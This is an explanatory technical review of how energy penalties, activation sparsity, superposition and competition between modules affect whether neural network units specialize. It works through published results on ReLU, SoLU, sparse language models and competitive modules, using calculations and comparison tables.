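With spare units and a nonlinear code, mixed units can therefore use as little energy as separate ones, though this does not show that mixing saves energy. Four separate units that split x and y into positive and negative parts in the same way would also use 2/3, the minimum for any nonnegative code with those readout weights. The five-layer ReLU networks had at least 180 units per layer, enough for the mixed version, but they still separated the variables. The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental, and energy only partly explains the separation.

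### Which combinations of values occur

The calculation for two units used independence at only one point, when it assumed that x and y sometimes reach their extremes together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that this is the part that matters most. Suppose that x and y are uncorrelated and that a mixed unit needs offset b, while two separate units carrying the same signals need offsets b₁ and b₂. The mixed unit is cheaper if

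b² < b₁² + b₂²

If the two signals can reach their minimums at the same time, b equals b₁ + b₂, and b² is always larger than the sum on the right. If they never reach their minimums together, b can be smaller.

Suppose x and y can only take values with |x| + |y| ≤ 1, which form a diamond instead of a square. Either variable can still reach −1, so the separate code still needs two offsets of 1, and their squares add up to 2. But x + y never falls below −1, so each mixed unit needs an offset of only 1/√2, and the squares add up to 1. The rest of the energy is the same for both codes, so the mixed code uses less energy in total.

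If the points fill the diamond evenly, x + y and x − y are independent. The units that look mixed in terms of x and y are then perfectly separated in terms of the sum and the difference. A network can therefore specialize in variables other than the ones an experimenter has named.

For linear networks that reconstruct their inputs exactly, Dorrell and colleagues derived a condition that determines whether the lowest-energy code for a dataset is separate. The condition depends on the outer edge of the data and on the correlations between variables. If all the extreme combinations occur, the lowest-energy code is separate even when the variables are correlated. In the two-digit experiment, by contrast, making the digits match more often prevented specialization. A single data point can therefore change the outcome, and they constructed a dataset in which removing one point turned a separate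 code into a mixed one.

Dorrell and colleagues used the same idea to explain conflicting recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that contains grid cells. In one experiment, rewards changed the grid cells' pattern so that it reflected reward as well as location. In another, the cells continued to represent location alone. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report their own position and their distance and direction from a reward. When rewards were in one of two fixed places in every room, the units mixed the two kinds of information. When some of the rooms had rewards in random places instead, the units kept position and reward separate, although the two were still correlated.

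### A network that reports what and where

Jacobs and Jordan used separate experts for their what-and-where task, but Dorrell and colleagues gave a similar task to a network with a single hidden layer of 25 units. In the simplest version, one pixel lights up in a 9 × 9 image made of nine 3 × 3 regions. The network outputs which region contains the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9.

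With ReLU units and penalties on the squares of activities and weights, the layer's units divided into two groups, one for each answer. Networks without these constraints also learned the task, but their units responded to particular combinations of the two answers. The result was the same with more complex shapes resembling letters. This comparison removes nonnegativity and the energy costs together, so the evidence that each is necessary comes from the earlier experiments with six variables.

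They then changed which of the 81 combinations appeared in training. Leaving out one combination at a corner of the range had little effect, because its neighbours are almost as extreme and removing it alone saves little energy. Leaving out more of that corner produced mixed units. Leaving out combinations along the diagonals, including one from each corner, did not force the units to mix. Repeating some combinations to make the two answers correlated caused less mixing than cutting off a corner, even when the answers were equally dependent statistically.

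The exact condition for linear networks does not apply to these nonlinear networks, but its main prediction held for them, for networks that reconstructed three variables, and for a method that learned to compress images. A designer who wants specialized units should therefore check whether the training data include cases where the subtasks' extremes coincide, since an energy penalty may not separate the subtasks otherwise.

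### Units, rotations and linear maps

If nonnegativity only determines a code's orientation, networks without it may still separate their computations, but along directions that do not line up with single units. Saha and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on cognitive tasks with tanh units, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. They also trained networks with softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive.

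They chose two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it had to decide which of two stimuli was stronger. They looked for a separation at three levels:

- At the unit level, each task must have its own set of units.
- At the orthogonal level, the experimenter may first rotate the axes of the activity, which leaves all distances and angles unchanged.
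- At the linear level, the experimenter may also stretch and skew the activity. A limit on the stretching prevents the map from magnifying tiny differences without bound.

For the last two levels, Saha and colleagues trained a transformation that divided the activity into a part for each task and a remainder. Each task's part had to be sufficient for that task. They then set one part to zero at every time step, converted the activity back into its original form and measured performance on both tasks. The table gives the double-dissociation scores.

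| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units were specialized for one of the two tasks, so silencing units was enough to separate them. In the tanh networks, no choice of units worked well. Even a search for a better assignment raised the score only to 0.08, far below the score after a rotation. (Every rotation is also a linear map, so an ideal search would score at least as well at the linear level. The drop from 0.73 to 0.70 shows that the search does not always find the best separation, and such small differences mean little.)

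The result fits the energy theory. Dorrell and colleagues proved that, if a linear network encodes each variable with a fixed strength, the squared cost of the weights is lowest when different variables occupy perpendicular directions. These directions need not be the axes of single units, but nonnegativity and the cost of activity then align them with units. However, comparing softplus with tanh does not isolate the effect of nonnegativity, because tanh also limits how large an activity can become.

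A low score at the unit level therefore doesn't show that a network is unspecialized. In a tanh network, an experimenter could not cleanly remove one ability by deleting units, but could at least partly remove it by suppressing a subspace. The experimenter could conclude that the computations are entangled only after also looking for separate subspaces and finding none.

Saha and colleagues also found subspaces for content and style in vision models and for syntax and semantics in language models. In these models, they mainly tested whether inputs close together in a subspace shared the relevant property, such as artistic style. This shows that the information is separable, but it is weaker evidence of separate computation than the recurrent network results, where damaging one subspace impaired performance on one task.

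Units can also look mixed because the experimenter has left out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to keep track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit encoded only one object. When they analysed the units using the positions of only two objects, the units that encoded the third appeared to respond to both of the others.

### How strong the energy penalty must be

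When a linear network must reproduce its variables exactly, the strength of the energy penalty doesn't affect whether the lowest-energy code keeps them separate, as long as the penalty is positive. Changing the relative penalties on weights and activity only changes how large the activities are. But real networks can trade some accuracy for lower energy, so the strength of the penalty affects both their accuracy and the size of the incentive to specialize.

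The example with x and y gives a sense of the scale. Let β be the strength of both penalties, and ignore the cost of input weights. A unit that carries x with activity m(x + 1), and whose readout weight is g/m, contributes gx to the output. For any given g, the best choice of m makes the combined cost of activity and weight about 2.31βg. The mean squared error is (1 − g)²/3, so the loss is lowest at

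g = 1 − 3.46β

until g reaches zero. The network loses a share (1 − g)² of the variance it should reproduce, which is 12β². The same calculation for the mixed code shows how much worse its total loss would be.

| Penalty strength β | Variance lost by the separate code | Extra loss of the mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.0015 |
| 0.01 | 0.12% | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.089 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0 |

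When the penalty is weak, the advantage of the separate code grows in proportion to β, while the error grows with the square of β. A small penalty can therefore favour specialization with almost no loss of accuracy. If the penalty is very small, however, the advantage is also small, and the units may take a long time to specialize during training. If the penalty is too large, it outweighs the benefit of representing anything, and both units become inactive.

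The published networks used penalties in the weak range. Whittington and colleagues trained their supervised networks for 300,000 updates with strengths of 0.001 for activity and 0.0001 for weights. In the what-and-where networks, Dorrell and colleagues typically used 0.01 for both and report negligible loss in all settings. These values do not carry over directly to other networks, because their effect depends on the scale of the outputs and on how the penalties are averaged.

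Whittington and colleagues also varied the weight penalty from 0.01 to 1 in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and then reconstructs it. They used images of coloured shapes that varied in six ways. Stronger penalties gave better separation, and models with the constraints combined good separation with accurate reconstruction. For comparison, they trained β-VAEs, which put a heavier penalty on the compressed code. On a second set of images, the β-VAEs with the best separation reconstructed the images poorly because they had stopped using some of the numbers. These results show that reconstruction can stay accurate over a wide range of weight penalties. However, the experiment varied only the weight penalty, and a variational autoencoder's loss already includes a penalty on activity.

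An energy penalty that is too strong relative to the task can reverse the effect. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on the four corners of a square, with one corner making up only 1% of the examples. When reconstruction errors were weighted heavily, the network reproduced all four points and kept the variables separate. When they reduced that weight, the network reconstructed the rare corner poorly, which allowed smaller offsets and a mixed code. Increasing the energy penalty shifts the balance in the same direction as reducing the weight on errors, so past a certain strength it can make units less specialized as well as less accurate.

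## Activation sparsity and features that share neurons

An energy penalty discourages strong responses, but a designer can also limit how many units respond. It is hard to predict whether this limit makes units specialize, partly because researchers use the word "sparse" for two different things. A feature is a property of the input that a network can represent, such as the presence of a German word, and it is sparse if it rarely occurs in the data. A unit is sparse if it is rarely active. A unit that is active on 1% of inputs may respond to one feature that occurs on 1% of them, or to ten unrelated features that each occur on 0.1%. The unit is equally sparse in both cases, but it is specialized only in the first.

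### Why rare features share units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that rare features encourage superposition. Their simplest networks compress a list of features, x, into a smaller number of hidden units, h, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 when it is absent and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when it is present. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on more important features. With five features and two hidden units, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time.

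The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. If the weights are 1 and −1, the unit's activity is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These outputs are wrong only when both features occur. When x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is absent, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, which is correct. When x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.5, the outputs are 0.1 and 0, so both are too low by 0.5.

Suppose each feature occurs independently with probability s. Both occur with probability s². When they do, the squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, so the loss is s²/3. The network could instead use the unit only for x₁ and always output the average value of x₂, which is s/2. The loss would then be s/3 − s²/4.

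| Probability s of each feature | Loss if the unit represents one feature | Loss if both features share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

For two equally important features, sharing gives the lower loss when s is below 4/7, or about 0.57. As features become rarer, the loss from leaving one out falls roughly in proportion to s, while the loss from sharing falls with s², so the relative advantage of sharing grows. The best arrangement changes abruptly where the two losses are equal. Elhage and colleagues found such changes both in their calculations and in trained networks.

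The ReLU at the output is essential because without it, an x₁ of 0.6 alone would produce −0.6 at the output for x₂, and either feature would cause an error whenever it occurred. A linear network therefore gains nothing by storing more features than it has hidden units.

The calculation also depends on a shortage of units. The networks in the energy experiments had enough units for every category, and categories that never occurred together received separate units, even though sharing would have caused no errors of this kind.

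### From shared directions to mixed units

The hidden units in this network are linear, so any rotation of its code works equally well, and training does not favor lining features up with single units. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five hidden units and examined the one with the lowest loss.

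| How often each feature occurs | What the five units represent |
|---|---|
| At least 50% of the time | One feature each |
| 20 to 50% | Three units have one feature each, and two units share three features |
| 12% | One unit has its own feature, and four units share six |
| 5 to 8% | All five units share eight features |
| At most 4% | Each feature corresponds to a pair of units |

Five units form exactly ten pairs, so the last arrangement has room for all ten features. This network only had to copy its input, which it could have done better without a ReLU in the hidden layer. In another test, the network had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 units. Without sharing, each feature needs two units, one for positive and one for negative values, so 40 units were enough for only 20 features. The units stayed specialized when features occurred 30% of the time. A few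 were slightly mixed at 10%, and all were highly mixed at 0.1%. At intermediate levels, the most important features tended to keep their own units.

Units can therefore become less specialized when each feature rarely appears in the input. Many features of language are far rarer than those in these tests. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people with a modest public presence, though each person's name presumably makes up less than one in a million tokens.

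Mixed units can have causes other than a shortage of units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that mixed units can also arise incidentally from noise or from regularization that favours sparsity. A sparsity penalty meant to separate features could therefore sometimes cause units to mix them.

### Three ways to limit activity

An L1 penalty on activity adds λ·Σ|h| to the loss. Like an L1 penalty on weights, in the simplest case it lowers each positive value by λ, but not below zero. The number of active units can vary from one input to the next. A top-k rule fixes this number by keeping the k largest activities in a layer and setting the others to zero. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each activity by its share of a total:

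SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax function turns the layer's activities into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest activities most of the total. The table shows how each method affects a layer of four units.

| Activities before | L1 penalty, λ = 1 | Top-k, k = 2 | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (3, 0, 3, 0) | (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
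| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

(The L1 penalty acts through training, so its column shows only the simplest case. The top-k rule has to break a tie in the last row.)

All three methods suppress patterns that spread a signal over many units, but none requires a unit to have a single meaning. For example, a top-k rule with k = 2 still allows a network to represent each feature by a pair of units, with each unit belonging to several pairs.

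Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on activity easily removes superposition in their toy models but raises the loss. An example with two features and one unit shows why. If the second feature has importance I and is active with a small probability s, storing it lowers the error by about I·s/3. With the weights held at 1 and −1, it also raises the penalty by about λ·s/2. The s cancels, so storing the feature lowers the total loss only if I is greater than 1.5λ. When the penalty stops the two features from sharing the unit, it does so by removing the less important one, which leaves the unit specialized but the network unable to represent that feature. This matches their description of the penalty as removing features below a threshold of importance.

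### Features hidden behind softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the feed-forward blocks of language models at Anthropic with softmax linear units. This made many neurons easier to interpret, but a model then performed only about as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by following the new function with a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With this change, models with up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

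Evaluators looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each, reading passages that activated it strongly, and counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with softmax linear units, compared with about 35% without them. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of only about five neurons out of 60, which could be due to chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two, so the new function was not responsible for the whole improvement.

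The LayerNorm may also have restored the mixed features. SoLU shrinks a signal spread over many units, but if no concentrated signal is present, the LayerNorm scales the whole layer up again, so later layers can still use the spread-out signal. To check for this, one of the researchers sorted about 1,000 examples of a neuron's activity before and after the LayerNorm. The neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but among its weak responses, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result is consistent with the recovery in performance.

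Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active. The 60% figure is therefore evidence that more neurons had one dominant feature, though these neurons may also have had weaker ones. Ablating such a neuron might still harm unrelated abilities that depend on its weaker responses.

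### Rewarding and penalizing class selectivity

Limits on activity change selectivity only indirectly. The term that Leavitt and Morcos added to the training loss of their image classifiers acts directly on the average selectivity index, SI:

Loss = classification error − α · (average SI)

A positive α rewards class selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. They averaged the selectivity index within each layer and then across layers, leaving out the output layer because it has to be selective for classes. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

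In a ResNet18 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images, the average index was 0.35 without the added term and test accuracy was 51.6%. With α = −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, the index was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy fell only when selectivity dropped further. In VGG16, a second type of network, cutting selectivity by a factor of five lowered accuracy by about 0.5%, and cutting it by a factor of ten lowered accuracy by about 1%.

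Rewarding selectivity had a much worse effect. Even the smallest positive α tested significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5. At α = 0.7, accuracy had already dropped, but most units still responded to at least 80% of inputs. The units had become more class-selective without becoming rarely active, so these results don't show that activation sparsity is harmful.

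A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to directions that mix several units. Leavitt and Morcos tested for this by searching for the most selective linear combinations of units. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty grew, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity into them. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the combinations barely changed. Class information therefore remained easy to extract near the output, where it is needed for classification.

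Earlier ablation studies gave conflicting results about whether selectivity helps a network. As Leavitt and Morcos recount, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks with more class-selective units generalized no better than other networks, or did worse. Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed this when they removed single units, but their results from removing many units together suggested that selectivity was useful. Ukita (2018) found that units selective for edge orientation were more important than less selective ones. Selectivity for a simple visual property may help a network even if selectivity for a whole class does not.

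Later ablation results, such as those on language models and on face-selective units, are also mixed, and they do not settle whether a network has to develop selective units. The energy-penalty experiments come closer to an answer, since they produced specialized units during training with negligible loss. Their results may differ from those of Leavitt and Morcos because an energy penalty lets the data determine which variables the units represent, while Leavitt and Morcos rewarded a division by class. Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied their term only to the first three or the last three layers, so the harm does not seem to come mainly from dividing early layers, whose features serve many classes.

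### Language models with very few active units

More recent work has limited activity mainly to save computation. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and Nvidia trained models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. They used ReLU units in the feed-forward blocks and added an L1 penalty on the blocks' activity. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 units in each block (about 16%) were active per token without the penalty, compared with 29 (about 0.5%) with the recommended penalty.

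This increased the model's prediction loss from 2.255 to 2.297, about 2%. A model with SiLU, a smoother activation function that is common in current models and leaves practically all units active, had a slightly lower loss of 2.240. The next table compares average accuracy on seven reasoning tests with and without the penalty, and gives the change in speed.

| Parameters | Accuracy without / with penalty | Speed when running the model | Speed of training |
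|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% / 40.4% | +17.0% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% / 44.7% | +18.1% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% / 46.2% | +18.8% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% / 48.8% | +20.5% | +21.9% |

(The training speed of the largest sparse model also reflects a larger batch on each processor.)

At each size, both versions were trained on the same amount of text, but not with the same amount of computation. In the time needed to train the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model, the sparse one could have been trained on about 12% more text, which might have made up some of the difference in loss. The penalty also can't be increased much without losing accuracy. Cetin and colleagues report essentially no drop in accuracy up to a penalty 1.5 times as strong, but their more detailed results show a fall from 46.4% to 44.8% at that strength.

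Silencing 99.5% of the units saves less than 99.5% of the computation. Each unit's activity is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The model has to calculate every gate to find out which units are active, and can then skip the other calculations for the silent ones. This saves at most two of the three matrix multiplications in a feed-forward block, and nothing in the attention blocks. The zeros are also irregularly placed, as they are with sparse weights, so Cetin and colleagues had to write special software to get any gain.

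Top-k rules also take time to find the largest values. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) timed a feed-forward block from a variant of Google's Gemma 2 9B that kept about 2% of its activities. The sparse block took 89 milliseconds with an older selection method and 38 with the new one, both slower than the ordinary block's 33. Standard training methods suit dense models, so *TopK Language Models* (2025) phases in the rule during training and leaves the final layers dense.

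Larger models seem to tolerate more activation sparsity. In the models that Cetin and colleagues trained, the average number of active units fell from 39 to 24 as the parameter count rose from 0.5 to 2 billion. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues found a similar trend across several families of models whose activities are not exactly zero (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025).

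None of these measurements shows that the active units are specialized, because Cetin and colleagues analysed how many units respond, in which layers and to which tokens, but not what individual units do. Predictable tokens, such as parts of web addresses, activated few units. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first tokens of a text. This suggests that activity increases with the amount of new information, but the same units could still respond to many unrelated words. Some units may also have stopped responding, which lowers the average number of active units without making any other unit more specialized. When the researchers reset such dead units during training, average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, while the loss stayed the same.

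There is a theoretical reason to expect less sharing in such models. Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition would probably not be the best solution if only active units required computation, because giving each feature its own unit would then require no extra computation. Models with an L1 penalty meet this condition only partly, since they still have to calculate a gate for every unit.

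The 35 small models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), built for interpretability research and trained on children's stories, allow a more direct test of the argument. They use a top-k rule and differ in feed-forward width and the number of active units. Loss fell as the layers became wider and as more units were active, so extra width can compensate for sparser activity. However, more units died in very wide layers with few active units, even though training regularly reset units that almost never fired. Adding units therefore does not guarantee that they will be used to separate features.

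## Competition between groups of neurons in one layer

A top-k rule makes single units compete to stay active. Whole groups of units can also compete, so that each input keeps one group active and silences the rest. Training on that input then changes only the active group, so different groups can learn different things. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues tried this with small groups of neighbouring units in *Compete to Compute*. Their networks tended to outperform networks without such competition and forgot less when the training data changed.

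Rossigneux and Haroun applied the idea to much larger groups. They divided a layer of an image classifier into modules, and the module that responded most strongly to an image handled it alone. They did not assign classes to modules in advance. They called the result sparse competitive modules.

### How a module wins an image

The strength of module k's response is the length of its activity vector:

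Eₖ = √(Σ a²)

The sum runs over the module's units. The module with the largest E keeps its activity, and the others are set to zero, in training and in use. The network has to calculate the whole layer before selecting a module, so the purpose is specialization rather than speed.

In Jacobs and colleagues' competition, an expert's share of the work depended on its error. Here it depends on the strength of the expert's internal activity, which isn't necessarily a sign of competence. Ly, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, removed the routers from two trained mixture-of-experts language models and chose experts by this strength instead. Mixtral 8×7B kept up to 95% of its accuracy, but Phi-3.5-MoE fell from 78.2% to 38.0% at best on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Networks can learn to make strength informative, however. When Ly and colleagues trained small language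 models with this rule from the start, the best averaged 44.5% on eight tests, compared with 43.7% for the best model with a router. The method wastes computation because every expert has to begin its calculation before the model can rank them, and *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) points out that this waste grows with the number of experts.

### Why the loss needs two entropy terms

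Rossigneux and Haroun add a routing loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the ordinary classification loss. They first turn the strengths into shares q that add up to 1, using a softmax, and then calculate

Routing loss = average of H(q) − H(average of q)

H is entropy, which is 0 when one module has the whole share and ln 4 (about 1.39 nats) when four modules have equal shares. The first term is low when one module gets most of the share for each image. The second term lowers the loss when the modules are used equally across a batch of images. The table shows three ways to assign four images to four modules.

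| Assignment | Average of H(q) | H(average of q) | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image goes to a different module with certainty | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| All four images go to module A with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image gives each module a quarter | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

With only the confidence term, the first two rows would be equally good, and the network could collapse into using module A for everything. Collapse also reinforces itself, because a module that responds slightly more strongly wins more images, gets more training and becomes even stronger. A collapsed layer would have about a quarter of its capacity. With only the balance term, the first and third rows would be equally good. All the modules would respond about equally to every image, and tiny differences would determine which one won.

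Neither term uses class labels, so a network could satisfy both by sorting images by brightness. Only the classification loss favours a division that helps the network recognize objects. The confidence term also rewards stronger activity, which is the opposite of what an energy penalty does. If the four strengths are 2, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest module's share is 48%, but if every activity is ten times as large, its share is over 99.9%.

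### Modules that compete for width

In the basic version, every module has the same number of units. In a second version, modules also compete for units. Rossigneux and Haroun place the layer's units around a circle and space the modules' centres evenly. The circle gives every module two neighbours to compete with, whereas modules at the ends of a line would have only one. Each unit belongs to the modules in proportions that depend on its distance from their centres and on the modules' widths, which the network learns. The widths add up to a fixed budget, so one module can grow only if others shrink, and a minimum width prevents any module from disappearing.

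The boundaries are soft in this version, so the modules overlap slightly. A unit halfway between two equally wide modules belongs half to each and keeps half its activity when either one wins. With four modules, learned widths raised the mutual information between class and module from 0.409 to 0.638 nats and barely changed accuracy. Rossigneux and Haroun used this version for most of their other experiments.

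### Accuracy and mutual information

The main network has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected hidden layers of 512 units each. In the main comparison, Rossigneux and Haroun divided the second hidden layer into four modules. They trained on ImageNet-100 (100 classes of photographs) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes of very small images). The clustered baseline is a network trained with a penalty on weights between predefined groups, a method Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*.

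| Network | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Mutual information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| Clustered baseline | 57.67% | 0.049 | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| Competitive modules | 57.84% | 0.649 | 48.94% | 0.493 |

The highest possible value with four modules is 1.39 nats, which would require every class to use a single module and each module to serve 25 classes. At 0.649 nats, knowing which module won is equivalent to narrowing 100 equally likely classes to about 52. In the ordinary network, knowing which module was strongest narrows them only to about 96.

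This comparison favours the competitive network. Its routing loss is exactly the negative of the mutual information between image and module, so training directly increases an upper bound on the mutual information between class and module. Nothing in the ordinary network's training encouraged its units to specialize according to the arbitrary quarters into which its layer was divided. Its low score shows that these quarters are uninformative, but a different grouping of the same units might have scored higher.

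Accuracy on ImageNet-100 falls by 0.93 percentage points, not much more than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.38 and 0.59). The clustered baseline loses slightly more on ImageNet-100 and nothing on CIFAR-100. These results provide little support for the claim that penalizing links between groups reduces accuracy, though they suggest that it leaves the modules unspecialized by this measure.

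### More modules and a learned router

Rossigneux and Haroun also compared their method with a learned router, a small added component that picks the module and has its own loss to balance use across modules. This is essentially a mixture of experts within one layer. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, followed by mutual information in nats.

| Modules | Clustered baseline | Learned router | Competitive modules |
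|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% / 0.05 | 57.6% / 0.50 | 57.9% / 0.64 |
| 8 | 58.7% / 0.06 | 55.5% / 0.78 | 57.8% / 0.89 |
| 16 | 57.6% / 0.11 | 51.0% / 0.90 | 56.8% / 1.30 |

With four modules, the learned router does about as well as competition by strength. With 16, it is 5.8 points less accurate. It also uses the modules less evenly, so some may have had too few examples to learn from. A router with a better-tuned balancing loss might have lost less accuracy. Competition by strength also lowers accuracy more with 16 modules, when only about 32 of the 512 units are active for each image. Even so, keeping a sixteenth of a layer active is a mild limit compared with removing nearly all the links, which the two-digit networks needed.

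The divisions partly matched human categories. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Networks with more modules also tended to subdivide the groups found by networks with fewer, although each network trained separately. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a network with four, 28% still shared one in a network with eight, compared with 14% by chance. The figure would have been about 48% if each module had split into two equal halves, so the hierarchy was only partial. The clustered baseline kept 22% of the pairs together, slightly below its chance level of 24%.

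### The cost of routing an early layer

The next table shows what happened when Rossigneux and Haroun divided different hidden layers into four modules. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the same trained network when all its modules stay active during testing. Each row comes from a single run.

| Layer divided | Ordinary network | Only the winner active | All modules active in testing | Mutual information |
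|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58.80% | 57.16% | 46.98% | 0.406 |
| Second | 57.92% | 58.06% | 53.54% | 0.505 |
| Third | 58.80% | 59.12% | 55.90% | 0.663 |
| Second and third | 58.12% | 59.42% | 36.24% | 0.615 and 0.307 |

Dividing the first hidden layer lowered performance by 1.64 points. (The article's text gives 3.04, which doesn't match its table.) Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that early features are general, so an image processed by only one module loses features it would have shared with other images. Later layers have already sorted the image by content, so choosing one module there removes fewer useful features. This fits the earlier results, in which penalties on connections and on energy had their clearest effects near the output.

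The small gains in the later layers probably mean little. The ordinary networks should differ only by chance, but their accuracies range from 57.92% to 58.80%. That spread is larger than the gains from dividing the second or third layer alone. The loss from dividing the first layer is about twice the spread, but it also comes from only one run.

Ly and colleagues found a related pattern in language models that choose experts by strength. The choices became more confident from early to late layers, which did not happen in ordinary mixture-of-experts models.

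### Modules that are recognizable but cannot work alone

Competition during training consists of the routing loss and the silencing of the losing modules. To separate the two, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the routing loss but left all its modules active. Different modules still came to respond most strongly to different classes. But the network performed poorly when only the strongest module remained active in testing, because its modules had learned to depend on one another.

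Training optimized only the modules' combined output, as with the two experts whose errors cancelled out. Silencing the losers forces the winner to supply everything the next layer needs. Class-specific activity is therefore not enough to show that a module can do its job without the others.

The reverse test also lowers accuracy (fourth column of the table). The accuracy of a network trained with one active module per layer drops from 59.42% to 36.24% when all the modules in two layers are active. The losing modules still produce signals, and the next layer was never trained to handle them together with the winner's. "Alone" has a limited meaning here because all images still share the convolutional layers, the undivided hidden layers and the final classifier.

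### What ablation adds

Rossigneux and Haroun tested whether accuracy on a class depends on its module. They assigned each class to the module that won most often for it, then silenced one module at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on that module's own classes with the loss on all others. The networks had four modules in each of the second and third hidden layers. Losses are in percentage points.

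| Network and layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Ordinary, second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Clustered, second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Competitive, third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Ordinary, third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| Clustered, third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |

The positive gaps that Rossigneux and Haroun treat as evidence that the modules are functionally relevant to their classes should be compared with the gaps in the ordinary network, not with zero. Silencing the quarter of a layer that responds most strongly to a class removes more of that class's signal than silencing another quarter, even if training did nothing to separate the classes. Units in ordinary networks may also specialize to some extent. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most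 Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, found that individual units in networks trained on synthetic data specialized in different patterns within a class.

In the second layer, competition widened the gap by only 0.41 points compared with the ordinary network, which is negligible for a single run. The ratio arguably matters more than the difference. When a competitive module was silenced, its own classes lost about twice as much as other classes, compared with one and a half times as much in the ordinary network. But other classes still lost 11 points, so these modules were far from exclusive to their own classes.

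The third layer provides much better evidence. The competitive network's gap there was nearly three times the ordinary network's, and every competitive module had a larger gap (at least 11.89) than any ordinary module (at most 8.91).

In these networks, mutual information, the measure the study relies on most, was twice as high in the second layer (0.615) as in the third (0.307). But the ablation gap, which tests necessity, was much larger in the third.

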